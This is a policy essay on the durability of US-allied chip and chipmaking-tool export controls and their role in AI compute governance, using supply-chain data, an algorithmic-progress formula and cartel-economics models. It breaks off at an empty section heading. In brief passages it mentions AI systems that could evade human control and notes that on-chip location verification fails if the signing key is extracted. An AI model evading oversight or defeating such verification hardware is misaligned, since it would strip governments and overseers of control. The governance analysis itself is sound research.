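# How long allied chip controls can last, and what that means for governing AI through computing power

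## AI chips, chipmaking tools and the countries that control them

Compute governance is the attempt to steer AI development by controlling the computing power, or compute, that AI models need. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips working together in data centres. A few companies in a few countries make those chips and the machines that produce them. Since 2019, the United States and some of its allies have blocked sales of certain chips and chipmaking machines to China, and have changed the list of restricted items over time.

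Proposals for restraining dangerous AI often depend on a supplier coalition, a group of states that together withhold a technology from a target. A government can cap what its own companies may train, or offer chips abroad in return for inspections, but neither measure achieves much if another country will sell the same hardware without conditions. How long the coalition lasts therefore matters, as well as how strict its rules are at the start.

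### Why compute looks governable

The argument for governing AI through computing power starts from the fact that chips are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four relevant properties. Large clusters of chips use so much electricity that outsiders can detect them. Sellers can withhold chips, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to keep from anyone. Officials can measure and report computing power in ordinary units. A few firms dominate several steps of production. Together, these properties would let governments see who is developing advanced AI and influence which systems get built, when and by whom.

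Countability has the clearest support of the four. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of around 20 million H100s, an Nvidia chip commonly used as a yardstick. But such estimates rest on company accounts and analysts' figures, and an inspector cannot use even a good world total to locate a particular chip. *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026) estimates that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a fixed stock of chips falls to less than a third of its former share of the world's compute in twelve months.

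Detectability is less certain. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips through the supply chain over searching for secret data centres, partly because better distributed training methods will let many scattered sites work as one. If they are right, compute governance depends more on the supply chain being narrow than the list of four properties suggests.

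Governments can ban sales outright, but more commonly they require exporters to get a licence before shipping. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025), a study for the Washington think tank CSIS, points out how much a licence rule depends on the officials who review applications. When the study was written, American officials generally applied a presumption of denial to applications to sell controlled chips to China, which made the licence rule a ban in practice. Japan's 2023 rules on chipmaking tools carried no such presumption, and European Union law lets a member state approve every application it receives. A government can therefore loosen its controls a great deal without repealing anything, which makes backsliding, the gradual retreat from an agreed restriction, hard to see from outside.

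Chip tracking is meant to show where the hardware is after it is sold. Scher and Thiergart describe a low-tech version, in which inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and leave cameras behind. They also describe a high-tech version, in which a chip replies to signals from servers at known places and the delay in its reply shows roughly where it is. The high-tech version fails if someone extracts the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies.

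Training limits go further and cap the total compute that a developer may use to train one model. To check compliance, a verifier could audit a data centre's record of what its chips did and re-run samples of the declared work. Another option is to slow the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips, so that each group can still run models for users but cannot usefully join a large training run. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, most of these techniques still needed years of research. They also observed that export controls make such schemes easier by concentrating compute in fewer countries, so that fewer governments have to take part.

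### From design to data centre

Nvidia, an American company, leads the design of AI chips. Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), a Chinese business report from August, gives it about 90% of the market for AI accelerators, the chips that do the heavy arithmetic. The January estimate behind *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* gives Nvidia a little over 60% of all AI compute, with Google and Amazon holding most of the rest. The most likely reason for the gap is that Google long kept its chips for its own data centres, so they were never counted as sales to customers. The difference barely matters for export control, since Google and Amazon are American too.

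Making a chip requires lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines come from ASML and the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* names these three companies as the main targets of a pending American bill on chipmaking equipment. ASML itself relies on German suppliers, including Zeiss for optics.

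The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) dominates fabrication, the manufacture of the chips themselves. It took a record 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). South Korea's Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC had 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). These shares include revenue from both old and new kinds of chip, so SMIC's near-tie with Samsung is weak evidence of how the two compare in AI chips. TSMC's share is larger for advanced chips, at over 90% of world production according to Allen and Goldston.

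An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside it that supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. Three companies supply nearly all of this memory. Jie (2026), in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix*, gives second-quarter revenue shares of 50% for SK hynix, 33% for Samsung and 18% for the American firm Micron. SK hynix and Samsung are both South Korean, so South Korean firms hold about five-sixths of the market. Samsung may since have taken the lead. 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reports that the investment firm Bernstein estimated third-quarter HBM sales at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix, using Korean export statistics rather than the companies' accounts.

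The finished chips go into data centres, most of which belong to American companies. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and that Google held the most. These figures measure ownership rather than location, and a data centre that an American company owns in another country is subject to both governments.

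### Why no state controls the whole chain

A buyer shut out of this market can try to buy finished chips, which are mostly American designs made in Taiwan. It can buy the tools and make chips at home, which involves the Netherlands and Japan, and South Korea for memory. Or it can use chips located in a third country. American guidance of May 2026 addressed this last route by clarifying when exports to Chinese-headquartered firms outside China need a licence (Park, 2026, *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*).

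The number of governments that must cooperate depends on the chokepoint, a stage with so few suppliers that their refusal to sell stops or slows the buyer. For EUV machines, the Dutch government is enough. For DUV machines, the Netherlands and Japan must both refuse, because a buyer turned away by ASML can buy from Nikon. For high-bandwidth memory, South Korea and the United States must agree. Park, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concludes that the United States cannot substantially slow China's progress without the allies that make memory and manufacturing equipment. An American official acknowledged to Reuters in October 2022 that the new unilateral controls would lose their effect over time if other countries did not join.

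No international body coordinates the countries' chip controls for them. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, adds items only by consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block an addition. Adding an item can take up to three years, and the founding document forbids measures against any particular state. The chip controls therefore rest on national laws, which differ considerably. The table is based on Allen and Goldston's March 2025 survey of these laws.

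| Government | What it can withhold | Main legal basis | What the law allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Chip designs, design software, many chipmaking tools, some memory | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations under it | Controls on listed goods, on named firms (through the Entity List), on particular uses, on services by Americans and on foreign-made goods; can single out China |
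| Netherlands | ASML's lithography machines | Article 9 of the EU Dual-Use Regulation; Strategic Goods Decree of 2008 | Can add goods on its own for reasons of public security; has no blacklist of firms; applies its rules to all countries in principle |
| Japan | Lithography and other chipmaking tools | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949 | Can add goods on its own, as it did with 23 types of tool in 2023; its list of suspect firms concerns weapons of mass destruction; does not name China as the target |
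| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory, some tools | Foreign Trade Act, amended in August 2024 | Can now adopt controls that a smaller group of states agrees on; had not yet done so for advanced chip technology |
| Taiwan | TSMC's fabrication | Foreign Trade Act of 1993 | Requires licences for 12 categories of wafer-making equipment bound for China; keeps its own entity list; restricts investment in China, and travel there by engineers, under other laws |

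The gap between American and allied controls on services may matter more than its place in a table suggests. Since October 2022, American citizens and companies have needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even when no controlled product is transferred. The allies apply controls of that kind only to weapons of mass destruction and, in the European Union, certain military uses. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the Netherlands and Japan still let their companies service equipment in Chinese plants, including machines those companies may no longer sell there. A machine sold before the controls can therefore stay productive with its maker's help.

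The Dutch and Japanese governments imposed their 2023 controls with powers they already had, in Japan's case under an act more than seventy years old. Allen and Goldston infer that an ally's willingness to act and its capacity to enforce matter as well as its legal authority. That seems right, so legal reform alone would not make the coalition durable.

### Reaching across borders

None of these allies can match the United States' power to impose extraterritorial controls, which restrict sales by foreign firms, usually because their products contain or rely on the controlling state's technology. In 2019, Japan began to require individual licences for hydrogen fluoride and other chipmaking chemicals bound for South Korea. It had no extraterritorial control to back this up, and Japanese firms responded by lawfully moving production to their subsidiaries in South Korea, which made the licensing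 rule much less effective.

The US Foreign Direct Product Rule closes this gap. It covers foreign-made goods that are the direct product of American technology or software, or that were made with equipment that is. In December 2024 the Commerce Department extended the rule to foreign chipmaking tools that contain any American-origin chip, and it treated a chip as American if American machines had helped to make it. Allen and Goldston note that effectively every chip in the world meets that test. Tom's Hardware similarly notes that virtually all chipmaking tools rely on some American intellectual property in their software or measuring systems. The December 2024 update also restricted South Korean high-bandwidth memory, even when the seller ships it from South Korea, with a possible exemption if South Korea adopts equivalent controls.

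Congress is now considering whether to go further with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act. According to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), the bill would give the American government 150 days to assess whether allies had adopted comparable restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking equipment. If they had not, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to their equipment. The Dutch trade minister told parliament in November that the Netherlands would not let others dictate its policies. Within days, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden had backed the Dutch position at a meeting of EU trade ministers. The EU's trade commissioner said there that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026).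 Xinhua is China's state news agency and has an interest in emphasizing the dispute, but the statements it reports were public.

### Three questions about durability

Arguments over whether chip controls will last tend to run together three questions that can have different answers.

The coalition lifetime is how long the members keep withholding what they agreed to withhold. It can end through open withdrawal or, more quietly, through exceptions and lax enforcement.

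The denial lifetime is how long the target country remains unable to make or obtain an adequate substitute for the controlled technology. It can end even if every allied country honors its commitments. TSMC stopped doing business with Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, in 2020 to comply with American rules. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights nevertheless found TSMC-made components in one of Huawei's AI chips, and reporting that month described a Chinese design company that had ordered chips from TSMC and passed them on. The target can also produce its own substitutes. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* cites analysts who expect Chinese firms to meet nearly all of their country's demand for AI chips. A large share of the home market does not show that the substitutes are adequate, however, because a ban on imports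 raises that share even if local chips are poor or scarce.

Chip controls could work as intended and still stop mattering if developers learned to build dangerous AI with the hardware they already had. Scher and Thiergart count algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same capability with less compute, among the core difficulties for any agreement that relies on monitoring chips.

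A regime that relies on scarce compute for safety fails when any one of its three conditions fails, so modest risks to each add up quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that each condition had a 10% chance of failing in any given year, independently of the others. The chance of all three lasting a year would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, and the chance of all three lasting three years would be about 39%. If the regime depended on only one condition, it would have about a 53% chance of lasting six years.

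The risks are linked. If China could make adequate chips, foreign suppliers would have less reason to keep forgoing sales to it, so the end of denial could also end the coalition. Conversely, a strict and united embargo can undermine denial by giving Chinese buyers more reason to pay for domestic substitutes. A remedy for one risk also does not resolve another. Compensating a Dutch or Korean firm for lost sales may keep its government in the coalition, but it does nothing about a Chinese factory that no longer needs the firm's products.

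## How long controls must hold under different AI safety strategies

Some AI safety strategies need chip controls to hold for months and others for decades, so a coalition too short-lived for one strategy may last long enough for another. The five main strategies are to keep a lead and use it for safety work, to keep chips from terrorists and rogue states, to deter rival powers from racing ahead, to build verification hardware into the chips, and to halt the most advanced AI by international agreement. Algorithmic progress is an obstacle to all five, and governments find it much harder to control than chips.

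### How better methods shorten denial

Suppose a restricted actor wants to train a model as capable as one that others have already built. With today's methods, it would need R times the compute it has. Algorithmic progress divides that requirement by g each year, while the actor's own compute multiplies by k each year through smuggling, legal purchases or domestic production. After t years the actor needs R/gᵗ, measured in units of its present stock, and it has kᵗ. It reaches its target when the two are equal:

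t = ln R / (ln g + ln k)

With R = 10 and g = 3, an actor whose compute stays the same (k = 1) arrives after 2.1 years. If its compute doubles every year (k = 2), it arrives after 1.3 years.

Controls can lower k and, if they start early, raise R. But the delay grows with the logarithm of R, so at g = 3 each tenfold increase in the shortage adds only 2.1 years. Permanent denial would require the actor's compute to shrink as fast as methods improve, which is two-thirds a year in this example. Export controls cannot do that, because they leave buyers with the chips they already have.

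The value of g is the weakest part of the calculation. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post revised in February 2026, collects three similar figures: about 3 from a study of falling prices for open models, about 4 from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and 2.8 from an estimate that the compute requirement halves every eight months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6, from a 2024 study.

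Other estimates are higher and much less certain. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models on a single capability scale and calculated how much less compute newer models needed to reach the same level. Their central estimate was 6, but it depended heavily on which family of Meta's Llama models they used to estimate the value of extra compute. Two families gave 4 or 5, and the third gave 20. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an informal Epoch AI newsletter essay, gives a guess of 10 when all stages of training are counted.

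The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers only models from 2023 to 2025 that reached some capability level with less compute than any earlier model. The median trend was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was 60-fold. Its forecast for the following year was about 20-fold. For an actor with a tenfold shortage, the formula gives the following arrival times.

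| Source of estimate | Central g | Stated range of g | Arrival if compute stays the same | Arrival if compute doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | None given | 2 to 6 | 3.3 to 1.3 years | 1.7 to 0.9 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 1 to 50 | 1.3 years | 0.9 years |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 2 to 50 | 1.0 year | 0.8 years |
| MIRI | 20 | 2 to 200 | 0.8 years | 0.6 years |

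The ranges matter more than the central figures. If g could be anything from 2 to 50, an actor with a tenfold shortage and no new chips could take anywhere from seven months to more than three years to arrive.

MIRI's approach probably fits a restricted actor best, because that actor is trying to reach a level someone else has already reached. A follower can also train a model on a leader's outputs, which is called distillation. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of an earlier language model's abilities using about 3% of that model's training compute. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models, so their figure may understate what a follower can do.

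Restricted actors may also have a lower g because, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), efficiency gains depend on the scale of training. For runs of 10¹⁶ operations, ten years of progress may have brought only a 20-fold gain (about 1.35-fold a year), compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for the field (about 2.7-fold a year). But the largest training runs now exceed 10²⁶ operations, so experiments at 10¹⁶ reveal little about an actor whose runs are only ten times smaller than the largest.

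The formula also assumes that g stays constant, which may stop being true once AI systems do much of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) simulates AI research with fixed compute and a fixed human staff. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations, including none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% of the fifth with the fastest. If this acceleration occurred, the arrival times in the table would be too long. Withholding more chips might not prevent it, because the simulations already hold compute fixed.

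### Keeping a lead and spending it on safety

A country that leads in AI could slow down when its models become dangerous and use its lead for safety work before rivals catch up. This strategy requires chip controls that are still keeping rivals well behind at that point. Since nobody knows when that will be, allies may have to maintain the controls together for many years, even if the pause itself is short.

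Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They work at MIRI and oppose this strategy, so its supporters might estimate a longer lead. If compute alone explained the gap, with g = 3 and the rival's compute doubling yearly, a six-month lead would correspond to a 2.4-fold shortage of compute for the rival, and a two-year lead would require a 36-fold shortage. These conversions are illustrative, but they show how much tighter controls would have to become to gain a modest amount of time.

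Whether a few months would be enough depends largely on whether people or AI systems do the safety work. Some AI companies hope to automate research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. Thousands of fast AI systems might then do years of research in a short pause. Scher and colleagues accept that this might work if developers had a detailed plan and were much more cautious than they are now. Their main doubt is that AI systems may become too dangerous to trust with the problem before they are capable enough to solve it.

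If the controls lapse early, the leader must either resume development or let the rival pass it. But the safety work it has finished remains useful, so a lead half as long as planned still has some value.

### Keeping chips from terrorists and rogue states

Terrorists start with much less compute than a great power, so the same controls delay them for longer. If a group has one ten-thousandth of the compute it needs and cannot get more, the formula gives a delay of 8.4 years at g = 3 and four years at g = 10. Both figures are illustrative, since no one has measured the shortage that such a group faces.

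Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want to keep AI from rogue actors long enough for societies to become more resilient, but do not expect to do so permanently. The controls must therefore hold until defences are ready against whatever the next models make possible, such as automated hacking or help with designing a virus. If the controls lapse sooner, attacks can begin at once, and even a long delay helps little if nobody uses it to build the defences.

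Chip controls serve this purpose only while the trained models stay secure. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 AI processors to train but only a few to run. A group that steals or downloads a dangerous model skips the training, so R no longer applies to it. Governments would then have to control very small amounts of hardware, which is much harder than stopping the sale of large clusters.

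### Deterrence between great powers

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a different arrangement for the great powers, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction. Each state holds back from pursuing superintelligence that would let it dominate the others because it expects its rivals to carry out their threat to sabotage the project. They could start with cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, attack the data centres.

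Deterrence probably depends less on a chip coalition than the other strategies do. A rival with plenty of advanced chips can still hold back if it cannot hide or protect a decisive project, so deterrence may survive even if chip controls on the rival lapse. But the threat works best while such projects need large, visible sites, and algorithmic progress shrinks those sites by reducing the compute required. If a dangerous project could fit into an ordinary building, deterrence would depend on intelligence gathering, which chip controls could no longer make easier.

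Hendrycks and colleagues do not intend the standoff to last for decades. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports deterrence as an alternative to racing, but gives two reasons to expect it to be temporary. Deterrence is more likely to slow AI progress than to stop it permanently. And if states learn to protect their projects from cyberattacks and other sabotage, they could threaten each other's projects only with missile strikes, which would make the standoff dangerously unstable. If the standoff collapsed early, the powers would probably resume racing, more suspicious of each other than before.

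### Waiting for verification hardware to spread

Future chips could carry hardware that reports, or even limits, what their owners do with them. Governments could then allow chips to be sold widely and still check that nobody was breaking an agreement. This plan needs the present coalition to hold until manufacturers have developed the hardware and enough of the world's chips contain it. If the coalition breaks up sooner, buyers who want to avoid inspection can go to another supplier.

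Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, repeats an earlier estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to spread widely enough, or five and a half to eight years in total. If work had begun in earnest when Ansari wrote, in April 2026, the hardware would be widespread between late 2031 and early 2034. Ansari warns that chipmaking may not stay concentrated for much longer than this, and that if it disperses, governments would lose the leverage to require the hardware.

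Rapid growth in chip production makes the changeover easier in one respect. If the world's compute keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, today's chips will make up less than 1% of the total after four years. But Scher and colleagues point out that danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, which can be large even when their share is small. If the world's stock were equal to about 20 million H100s, a hidden 0.5% would be the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, enough for a training run at the top of Barnett's range.

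Algorithmic progress makes the wait riskier, because chips that seem too few to matter now could matter by the time the new hardware is in place. At g = 3, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 240 after five and a half years and about 15 after eight. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Aarne and Petrie propose a census of existing chips, inspections, and a recall of some chips so that technicians can add the hardware. They concede that a census could not prove that there are no secret government data centres, but they expect it to leave only a small amount of compute unaccounted for.

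### A verified halt

Scher and colleagues propose the agreement that would need controls to last longest. It would stop progress towards superintelligence until developers could build it safely, which Scher and colleagues say could take decades. A pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they doubt that it would be enough. They would lift the restrictions only after researchers had built up a record of solving alignment problems over several years, and perhaps after governments had also dealt with dangers such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power.

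Scher and colleagues propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor every cluster larger than 16 H100s. Controls on chips and chipmaking tools would keep states outside the agreement from becoming the next frontier developers. Without enforcement against those states, Scher and colleagues expect the next closest developer to catch up in a couple of years.

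Chip controls alone could not hold for decades. Using a historical estimate of annual algorithmic progress (g = 3), Scher and colleagues calculate that the size of cluster requiring inspection would have to fall threefold every year. Starting from 16 chips, the limit would reach a single chip in about two and a half years, or in little more than one year at g = 10. Soon afterwards inspectors would have to watch home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable and perhaps impossible. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute requirement 7.2-fold by itself.

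They therefore want to restrict research as well as chips. Theirs is the only one of the five strategies that tries to lower g directly. Success would make a chip shortage last much longer, though perhaps not long enough. If restrictions cut progress to 20% a year and a violator acquired no more chips, a tenfold shortage would last 12.6 years and a hundredfold shortage about 25. Scher and colleagues think enforcement is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. That advantage would largely disappear if AI systems could do the research themselves.

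An early lapse would be worse here than under the other strategies. The agreement leaves existing chips in use so that people can keep benefiting from current AI, but a government that broke the agreement could quickly use those chips for training. Scher and colleagues chose this milder version to make the agreement more acceptable. They estimate that if states dismantled the chips and the factories first, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild.

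### Whether it is enough to govern the frontier

Some researchers reply that governments need not enforce any fixed limit for long. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, observe that better methods let small actors build what only large ones could build before, but also let large actors build something better still. If everyone has access to the same methods, the actors with the most compute keep reaching new capabilities first, so they can test for dangers and prepare defences before others catch up. Aarne and Petrie conclude that international governance can probably succeed by following "the ever-moving frontier" instead of defending static limits.

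The arrival formula partly supports them. The compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If a restricted actor starts with a tenth of the leader's compute and gets no more, its shortage is 50-fold after one year and 250-fold after two. At g = 3, the delay before it can copy the leader's newest model grows from 2.1 years to 3.6 and then to 5.0. Even if controls cannot prevent the actor from eventually getting any particular capability, they can lengthen the warning time before it gets the next one.

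This reply works only while the leading country keeps expanding. If that country pauses to use its lead for safety work, or joins a halt, the gap stops growing. The reply therefore helps strategies that let frontier development continue, but does little for those that depend on stopping it.

The warning time is also useful only if defenders can act on it. In cybersecurity they often can, since a stronger model can find software flaws before attackers exploit them with weaker ones, though someone must still repair every important system. Biology may be different. If designing a dangerous virus takes a fixed level of skill, an attacker who reaches that level can do it whether or not someone else has a better model. Pilz and colleagues themselves warn that some fields may favour attackers so strongly that even a superior model cannot protect people, and Scher and colleagues expect at least one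 technology of this kind to appear.

Leaders can also lose the warning time by publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Pilz and colleagues regard such a release as irreversible. The reply also works only if the leader can control its own systems. Pilz and colleagues list evading human control among the dangerous capabilities that would appear first in the largest developers' models. The leader's extra compute is no defence against that danger, because its own model is the source. Following the frontier is therefore a reasonable answer to misuse by weaker actors in fields where defence works, but a poor answer to loss of human control, the main worry behind the proposed halt.

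### Losing the ability to restrain AI

In August 2026, Barnett, another MIRI researcher, examined how governments could lose the option of restraining AI. His model was the regime Scher and colleagues proposed, which would limit training, monitor data centres and restrict research. He found 15 ways such a regime could become impractical, which fall into four groups: governments lose track of the hardware, limits on training stop working, someone builds a catastrophically dangerous model, or restraint becomes politically impossible.

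Barnett rated how hard each of the 15 developments would be to undo. He judged four reversible, six difficult to reverse and five almost impossible to reverse. Three of the reversible ones are political, including a refusal by states to accept inspections. The almost impossible ones include continued algorithmic progress and the creation of a dangerous model. Even if the owner of such a model deleted it, they could not reliably prove that no copies remained. Some developments could also cause others, and Barnett says eight of the other 14 could lead directly to the creation of a dangerous model.

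For a chip coalition, the most relevant pathways are the spread of chips and of the ability to make them, both of which Barnett rates as difficult to reverse. If controls were loosened for three years, the effects would last longer than that. Governments could restore the old rules quickly, but they could not easily find and retrieve the chips and machines that companies had delivered in the meantime. Barnett considers new production much easier to track than chips already sold, and he recommends export controls on chipmaking tools partly to keep production concentrated.

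Barnett puts recent estimates of g between 3 and 60, and argues that a restraint lasting more than a few months would need some limits on research. His conclusion is stricter than the formula alone requires, since with frozen compute, a tenfold shortage would take about two years to overcome at g = 3 and about seven months at g = 60. But his regime has to hold against every actor, including those that start close to the limit, and an actor with only a twofold shortage would reach the limit in about eight months even at g = 3.

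Barnett's ratings are judgments rather than measurements, and he gives no date by which the option would disappear. No one knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do until its developers train it, so governments may recognise a point of no return only after passing it. Barnett concludes that they should act early, but because of the same uncertainty he cannot say how many years of control would be enough.

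## What cartel economics says about supplier coalitions

Supplier coalitions resemble cartels, which economists have long studied. In a cartel, competing firms agree to restrict output or fix prices, but each could earn more for a while by breaking the agreement while the others keep it. A government that refuses to sell chipmaking machines to China faces much the same temptation when another country makes similar machines. Cartel theory helps explain when members resist this temptation, and the histories of past cartels show how long they usually did. Both need adjusting before they apply to chips, because governments withhold technology for security and lose money by doing so.

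### How a cartel holds together without a court

Cartel members usually cannot enforce their agreement in court, so they have to police one another. Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, argued that their main difficulty is finding out who has cheated. A member can take business from the others by secretly offering customers a lower price. The more customers it approaches, the more likely a rival is to hear about it. If each discount has a 1% chance of reaching a rival, there is a 63% chance that a rival will hear of at least one in 100. Stigler therefore expected cheating mainly in sales to large buyers.

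China's leading chipmakers are large buyers. A government would still struggle to hide the sale of a lithography machine to one of them, but it could more easily hide a repair visit, a shipment of spare parts or a lenient interpretation of its own licence rules. Stigler expected something similar of firms, which often disguise a discount by changing other terms of the sale.

Getting caught cheating matters only because the members will deal with each other again. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) sets out the standard calculation. Two firms split a profit of π a year equally while both keep to the cartel price. A firm that slightly undercuts the other takes the whole π for one year, but a price war then wipes out both firms' profits for good. The choice depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a firm values next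 year's profit relative to this year's. Sharing the market forever is worth (π/2)/(1 − δ), which is at least the π from undercutting when δ is at least 1/2.

With n equal firms, each receives π/n for cooperating but can take the whole π by cheating, so the threshold rises to 1 − 1/n, which is 0.67 for three firms and 0.9 for ten. Ivaldi and colleagues add that the prospect of a new competitor weakens a cartel, because the members have less future profit to lose while the gain from cheating today stays the same.

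In this simple model everyone sees cheating at once, so nobody cheats and price wars never happen. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) makes the model more realistic by hiding each firm's output from its rivals. The firms see only the market price, which may fall because a member has produced too much or because demand is weak. They agree that whenever the price drops below a trigger level, they will all compete normally for a fixed period and then go back to restricting output. Nobody cheats in this model either, but price wars still break out whenever demand is low enough. The firms go through with them even though they know nobody cheated, because otherwise producing too much would carry no risk.

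Allies face similar uncertainty when an unexpectedly advanced Chinese chip appears. A member may have sold too much, smugglers may have evaded the rules, or Chinese engineers may have improved their own methods. But the allies could not use Green and Porter's remedy of a temporary price war. A cartel can raise prices again afterward, but machines sold during a year of open trade would stay in Chinese factories. Green and Porter also assume the industry is stable over time, which fits a technology race poorly.

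### The same game with security as the reward

The calculation changes when the purpose is denial, meaning that the target goes without the technology. Suppose each member gains a security benefit b in every year that all of them withhold, and forgoes sales worth s. A member that defects sells m times s in the first year, because it may also serve customers whom the others turn away. It keeps b for that year, since the target needs time to put the new machines to use. From the second year everyone sells, so b disappears and each member earns s. The two choices are worth:

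Withholding: b / (1 − δ)

Defecting: b + ms + δs / (1 − δ)

Withholding is worth at least as much as defecting when:

δ ≥ ms / (b + (m − 1)s)

If b = 1 and s = 0.5, a member that would gain no extra customers by defecting (m = 1) keeps withholding as long as its discount factor is at least 0.5. If it could triple its sales (m = 3), the threshold rises to 0.75.

A government's discount factor reflects its confidence that the coalition will last as well as its patience. Suppose a government values next year's benefits at 96% of this year's, but sees a one-in-six chance each year that the coalition will break up for some unrelated reason. It should then act as if its discount factor were 0.96 × 5/6, or 0.8. A government that expects the coalition to fail therefore has more reason to leave, which can cause the coalition to fail.

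The benefit b will probably fall over time, because withholding achieves less each year as the target learns to make its own substitutes. Suppose b starts at 1 and falls 20% a year. With s = 0.5, m = 1 and a discount factor of 0.8, the condition fails once b drops below 0.625, after about 2.1 years. The table repeats the calculation for other values.

| Forgone sales (s) | Threshold at the start, m = 1 | Years until the condition fails, m = 1 | Threshold at the start, m = 3 | Years until the condition fails, m = 3 |
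|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 5.2 | 0.50 | 3.7 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.1 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.90 | Fails at once |

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured b for any ally, but they show that the result is sensitive to lost sales. With m = 1, halving s from 0.5 to 0.25 extends the coalition's life from 2.1 to 5.2 years. This is the basic argument for compensating members.

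The table also assumes that members never look ahead and treat each year's value of b as permanent. If they foresee the decline, they defect sooner, and in the example with s = 0.5 and m = 1 they defect immediately. Their best joint plan is to withhold for four years, while b is still greater than s, and then start selling. That plan is worth about 3.3 to each member, but selling from the first year is worth 3.5.

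A known end date makes a coalition unstable even when its members would gain more by withholding together than by selling. In the last year of withholding, no member has any future benefit to lose, so each would rather sell. Since members expect the coalition to fail that year, they have no reason to withhold the year before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. In practice, governments do not know when the target will catch up, which makes this unravelling less likely. An official forecast that China will be self-sufficient by a particular year could make it more likely.

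### Who gains when the agreement ends

A successful cartel raises its members' profits. Levenstein and Suslow, in their encyclopedia entry *cartels*, cite a survey that puts the median overcharge at about 25%. A firm that causes the cartel to collapse loses those extra profits, as do the other members.

A company under export controls, by contrast, would gain if the coalition collapsed. ASML and its competitors could sell more machines under the open trade that is supposed to punish a defector, so they have a lasting reason to lobby against the controls. Only the governments would lose, because they would give up the security benefit. The threat of collapse therefore deters a government only if it cares more about that benefit than about its companies' revenue. In the formula, the threshold reaches 1 when s equals b, and beyond that point the coalition cannot hold, however patient its members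 are.

Governments may also disagree about how large the benefit is. Firms can read their profits in their accounts, but governments have to estimate b, which depends on what China would have done with machines it never received. Suppose one government puts b at 1 and its ally puts it at 0.6. With s = 0.5 and m = 1, the first needs a discount factor of at least 0.5 to keep withholding and the second needs at least 0.83. The coalition ends when its least convinced essential member stops withholding, even if the others would continue.

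### Substitutes and sole suppliers

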